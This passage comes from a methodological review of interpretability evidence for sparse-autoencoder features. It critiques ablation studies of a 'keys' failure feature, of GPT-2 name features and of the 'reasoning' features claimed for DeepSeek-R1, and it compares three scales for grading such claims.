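The feature's published AUC is 0.839, so searching the prompt for "keys" would predict failure equally well. A probe on the raw activations reached 0.929, and one on the 100 strongest features reached 0.927.

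Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ablated the feature at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% the model reaches on the other prompts. Instead it fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two). The 95% interval around two out of 45 is about 1% to 15%, so the ablation can't have restored much accuracy. They didn't run a random control, but accuracy didn't recover, so there was no improvement to compare with one.

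The claim that this feature causes the failures therefore gets no further than the test for action relevance. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave open the possibility that the damage happens before layer 8 or that several features cause the failures together. The second explanation is plausible because removing the "keys" prompts reduces the number of features significantly associated with failure or success from 146 to 5, so most of the 146 probably respond to the same word. Ablating them together is the natural next test.

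The near-ties among these features also explain why feature 17,491 came first in only one of five runs with different evaluation seeds, which set the random choice of prompts. The features that replaced it were in the original top five. The failures recurred in every run, at rates of 75% to 93%.

The model may not rank the wrong name above the right one. The scoring counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, and "the keys to" often continues with "the house" or "the car". The logit difference between the two names would show whether it does, and could also reveal a small effect of the ablation that accuracy misses.

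### Name features in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a five-stage method for testing features:

1. Probe design: write down the hypotheses, and what would count for or against them, before collecting data.
2. Feature extraction: find candidate features, for example with an SAE.
3. Causal validation: use ablation, steering or patching to see whether the candidates affect the output.
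4. Robustness testing: repeat the tests on reworded prompts and new kinds of input.
5. Deployment integration: combine the features with other safeguards and measure the error rates.

Munigety, an independent researcher working alone, tried the method on the same task and model. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the SAE had only 1,024 features and was trained on 2,000 prompts from this one task, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the tests than as evidence about larger models.

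For each of the 16 names in the prompts, there was a feature whose average activation was at least 30 when the name was the right answer and at most 7 when it was the repeated name. This is good evidence for a label, because the prompts that repeat the name are hard negatives, containing the same name in the other role. But the labels "Mary is the right answer" and "the model is about to write Mary" fit the data equally well, since GPT-2 preferred the right name on every test prompt.

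The labels also depend on the names used in training. On eight new names, none of the ten most selective features was the most active one. Other features were more active, and some responded to several names. One responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The SAE may therefore have a separate feature for each name because its training prompts contained only a small set of names.

Ablating a name's feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8, on prompts where that name was the answer. The right name went from about 43 times as likely as the wrong one to about 22 times. The logit difference barely changed on other prompts, but the feature was nearly inactive on many of them, so there was little to remove. The experiment lacked a control that ablated other features about as active on the same prompts. About 87 features are active at a time, so there are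 many candidates for this control.

Munigety then ablated the fifteen most selective features together. The model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts, which Munigety takes as a sign of redundant pathways. However, the features serve different names, and only one name is the right answer on each prompt. Ablating many of them at once therefore removes about one relevant feature per prompt. The numbers for ten features fit this account. They cover ten of the 16 names and have an average effect of 0.65 when ablated one at a time. If the names are equally common, ablating all ten should lower the average logit difference by

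0.65 × 10/16 = 0.41

The measured drop was 0.39. The 98% figure is hardly better evidence of redundancy than a single ablation. A proper test would ablate several features active for the same name.

Munigety also reports that more selective features tend to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). With ten features, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.09, so it is weak evidence at most.

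The robustness tests are more informative. Munigety changed the sentence to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". The name features stayed active, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. But the average effect of ablating them fell to 0.42 logits, which is 53% below the 0.89 measured with the original wording in this set of tests and 37% below the 0.67 measured in the earlier set. The figures for single features are too noisy to rely on. The effect for "Sid" in the original wording was 0.34 in one test and 0.85 in another. Still, the average supports Munigety's distinction between a feature that reliably detects something and one that reliably affects the output.

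These features meet the standard for interpretability, at least for the 16 training names. They are probably action-relevant, but they don't meet that standard without random controls. Munigety patched attention heads and whole activations but did not patch or steer the features, and used only one SAE, so the evidence falls far short of showing that they are causal mediators.

### Reasoning features

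Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues observed that these models keep using certain words when they reason. AIRI, the Moscow institute where several of them work, gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples. The researchers hypothesized that such words mark moments of reasoning, so they trained an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and looked for features that are selectively active on them.

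Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features found in similar ways respond to reasoning or only to its vocabulary. They required a reasoning feature to activate on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that contains phrases common in reasoning, and stay active when the reasoning is reworded. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text.

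The cue-insertion test adds a few of the tokens that most strongly activate a feature to ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became more active, depending on the combination tested. In the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, 77 of 100 features did so on mathematics problems and 59 of 100 on general questions.

These totals include weak effects and count each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens. Counting only large effects lowers the figures for that SAE to 46 and 25. The test also compares ordinary text with and without the tokens. A feature could respond to an inserted "wait" and still respond much more strongly to real reasoning.

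The rewriting test covered 248 of the candidates that had not responded to insertion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. One kind was text without reasoning that should activate the feature to more than half its maximum on the reasoning texts. The other was reasoning rewritten to keep the feature below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each before classifying the feature. It classified none of the 248 as a reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases.

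A score of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence than it appears, because a persistent search can find a few counterexamples to most labels, including labels that are right nearly all the time. The main experiments have no positive control, such as running the same search on features with uncontested labels to see how many survive. Paraphrasing can also remove some of the reasoning. If a feature detects doubt about the previous step, a paraphrase that drops "wait, let me check" may remove that doubt too.

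Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect features for cue words. Suppose a reasoning activation is

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue and g is variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. With a perfect set of orthogonal features, the sparsity penalty λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets the smallest to zero. The cue has one large coefficient and survives. The variation has many small ones and mostly vanishes. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and k − 1 = 100, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size, while the rest keeps at most

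√(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u = 5.4%, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b) = 2

This explains why an SAE would favour "wait" if reasoning is spread thinly over many directions. If a reasoning step had a few strong directions, the penalty would not suppress them either. The result shows that the problem can occur, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test on Gemma 3 12B, raising each of three candidate features to twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes in accuracy as minimal. The first two drops are large, but the test had no random control.

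The label "reasoning" fails the interpretability test for the candidate features that Ma and colleagues tested, although a label about reasoning vocabulary might pass. The evidence is less direct for the features that Galichin and colleagues chose, because Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but picked features by a different rule, so the two sets may differ. Galichin and colleagues chose features for their response to cue words, so those features probably do respond to such words. It is still unclear whether they distinguish a "wait" that begins a correction from a "wait" about waiting for a bus.

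In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the two studies in this dispute concern different claims. Steering a feature can change how a model reasons even if the feature responds to a phrase. They recommend varying the cue words independently of the reasoning a problem requires.

### Three other grading scales

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade each kind of claim separately. The table condenses their criteria.

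| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is accurate | Chosen examples that activate the feature | Correct predictions on unseen positives and negatives | Success on hard negatives and against similar features |
| The feature predicts an outcome | Correlation in the training data | Held-out results compared with a relevant baseline | Success on new kinds of data, with checks for confounding and leaks |
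| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Shared activity, or effects without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Counterfactual inputs, control of reconstruction error and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines, with tests of robustness and persistence |

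Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, from an online project that assesses claims about mechanisms, instead uses one ladder with five tiers. Each tier adds requirements to the one before:

- Proposed: a falsifiable claim and at least one measurement.
- Causally suggestive: ablation changes the behaviour by more than a random control of the same size does.
- Mechanistically supported: the mechanism can produce the behaviour with little help, affects it much more than unrelated behaviours, and does so consistently.
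- Triangulated: methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new prompts or in a model of another size.
- Validated: the account is complete within stated limits and has made a new quantitative prediction that came true.

A claim's weakest area of evidence sets its tier. Outside the tiers, a claim can be "underdetermined", when rival explanations fit equally well, or "disconfirmed", when the evidence contradicts it. The project places the original evidence for GPT-2's name circuit in the second tier and reserves the top tier for cases such as a toy network that does modular addition.

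Barez and colleagues use five separate dimensions and no overall grade. One of them, causal validity, includes scores for necessity and specificity. If M is a measure of some behaviour, then

necessity = 1 − M(with the feature ablated) / M(unedited)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

The sum includes the target. They also ask for comparisons with random components of matched size.

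Applying these criteria to the three cases gives the following verdicts.

| Claim | Working rule | Lamsiyah and colleagues | Mechanistic Validity | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 causes the failures | Stops at action-relevant | Moderate for prediction, weak for mechanism | Disconfirmed | Necessity −0.02, specificity 1 |
| Name features help produce the answer | Interpretable, but no random control for action relevance | Moderate for mechanism | Proposed | Necessity 0.18, specificity probably high |
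| Reasoning features represent reasoning | Stops at interpretable | Weak for the label | Underdetermined | Neither score measured |

The working rule gives a claim the same grade whether it failed a test or was never tested. Mechanistic Validity improves on this by separating the two cases. A prediction based on the "keys" claim was false, while the name features lack only a control that would be easy to run. "Disconfirmed" applies only to the claim about this one feature at layer 8, and a claim about a group of features would still count as "proposed".

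On the survey's scale, the "keys" feature earns a moderate grade for prediction because the study used held-out data and a raw-activation baseline. That grade is fair, but a feature that detects a single word could earn it too. The scale requires the check for confounding, which would reveal this, only at the next level up.

The ratings differ most for the name features. Ablating these features had the predicted effect. On Lamsiyah and colleagues' scale, this is moderate evidence that they play a role in the mechanism, although a strict reader could call it weak because the experiment lacked adequate controls. Mechanistic Validity puts the claim in its lowest tier because of the missing control, regardless of the size of the effect. The strict rating is more useful for deciding which experiment to run next, but the moderate one is probably closer to the truth about the features, since the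 effect on each name matches what its feature detects.

The formulas of Barez and colleagues can give misleading scores. Ablating the "keys" feature raised the number of failures from 42 to 43, so its necessity for failure is 1 − 43/42, or −0.02. Its specificity is a perfect 1 because accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change, even though that score comes from a single prompt that changed in the wrong direction.

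Specificity also depends on how many behaviours the experimenter tests. Suppose a name feature has an effect of 0.67 on its own name and a meaningless 0.02 on each of the others. Its specificity is 0.67/0.77, or 0.87, with five other names, but drops to 0.67/0.97, or 0.69, with fifteen.

Their measure of consistency across paraphrases is lenient:

consistency = 1 − Var(s) / E[s²]

where s is the effect of the edit on each paraphrase. Applied to Munigety's two average effects, 0.89 and 0.42, it gives 0.89, which looks reassuring for an effect that has halved. Reporting the effects themselves is more informative.

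### Can one scale rank every feature?

A feature can have an effect without having a readable label, so interpretable, action-relevant and causal mediator should not form an ordered scale in which a feature has to pass each test before the next one counts. The robot features of Jin and colleagues illustrate this. In language models, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one, which raised the model's score for the answer (*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*). This result doesn't depend on whether the labels for those features are correct.

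A feature that qualifies as a causal mediator is also action-relevant, because ablating it and patching it both change the model's actions by more than random controls do. The accuracy of the feature's label is graded on a separate scale, because it neither implies an effect on actions nor follows from one.

Whether a bad label should lower a causal claim's grade depends on how the researcher words the claim. "Ablating feature 622 lowers the score for 'Mary'" doesn't depend on what the feature represents, so a poor label shouldn't lower its grade. "GPT-2 uses its representation of the recipient to choose the name" is false if either the label or the causal role is wrong, so it should get the lower of the grades for those two parts. The lower grade should also apply when someone deletes a feature because it is labeled "deception".

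Mechanistic Validity's ladder can accommodate this, because it grades claims and a claim can identify a feature by its number. The project's own *Case Study* applies the ladder less carefully. It grades SAE features as a class, between "proposed" and "causally suggestive", for three main reasons: other methods may not find the same features, other training runs may not either, and the labels may be wrong. Doubt about a label is not a reason to lower the grade of a measured effect.

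Giving the whole class a single verdict also hides important differences in evidence. The groups of features that Marks and colleagues removed from a biased classifier have much stronger causal support than a typical feature with an automatic label. Some of the gaps listed in the case study are also out of date. It lists comparisons across training data and across models as untested, but Peng and colleagues have made both.

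Separate scales let a researcher advertise the best score and leave out the rest. Barez and colleagues try to prevent this by asking researchers to report all five dimensions every time, including cases where the method failed. For a single feature, one grade for the label and another for the causal role would cover most of what a reader needs. The "keys" feature would then get a fair grade for a corrected label and a failing grade for the claim that it causes the errors.
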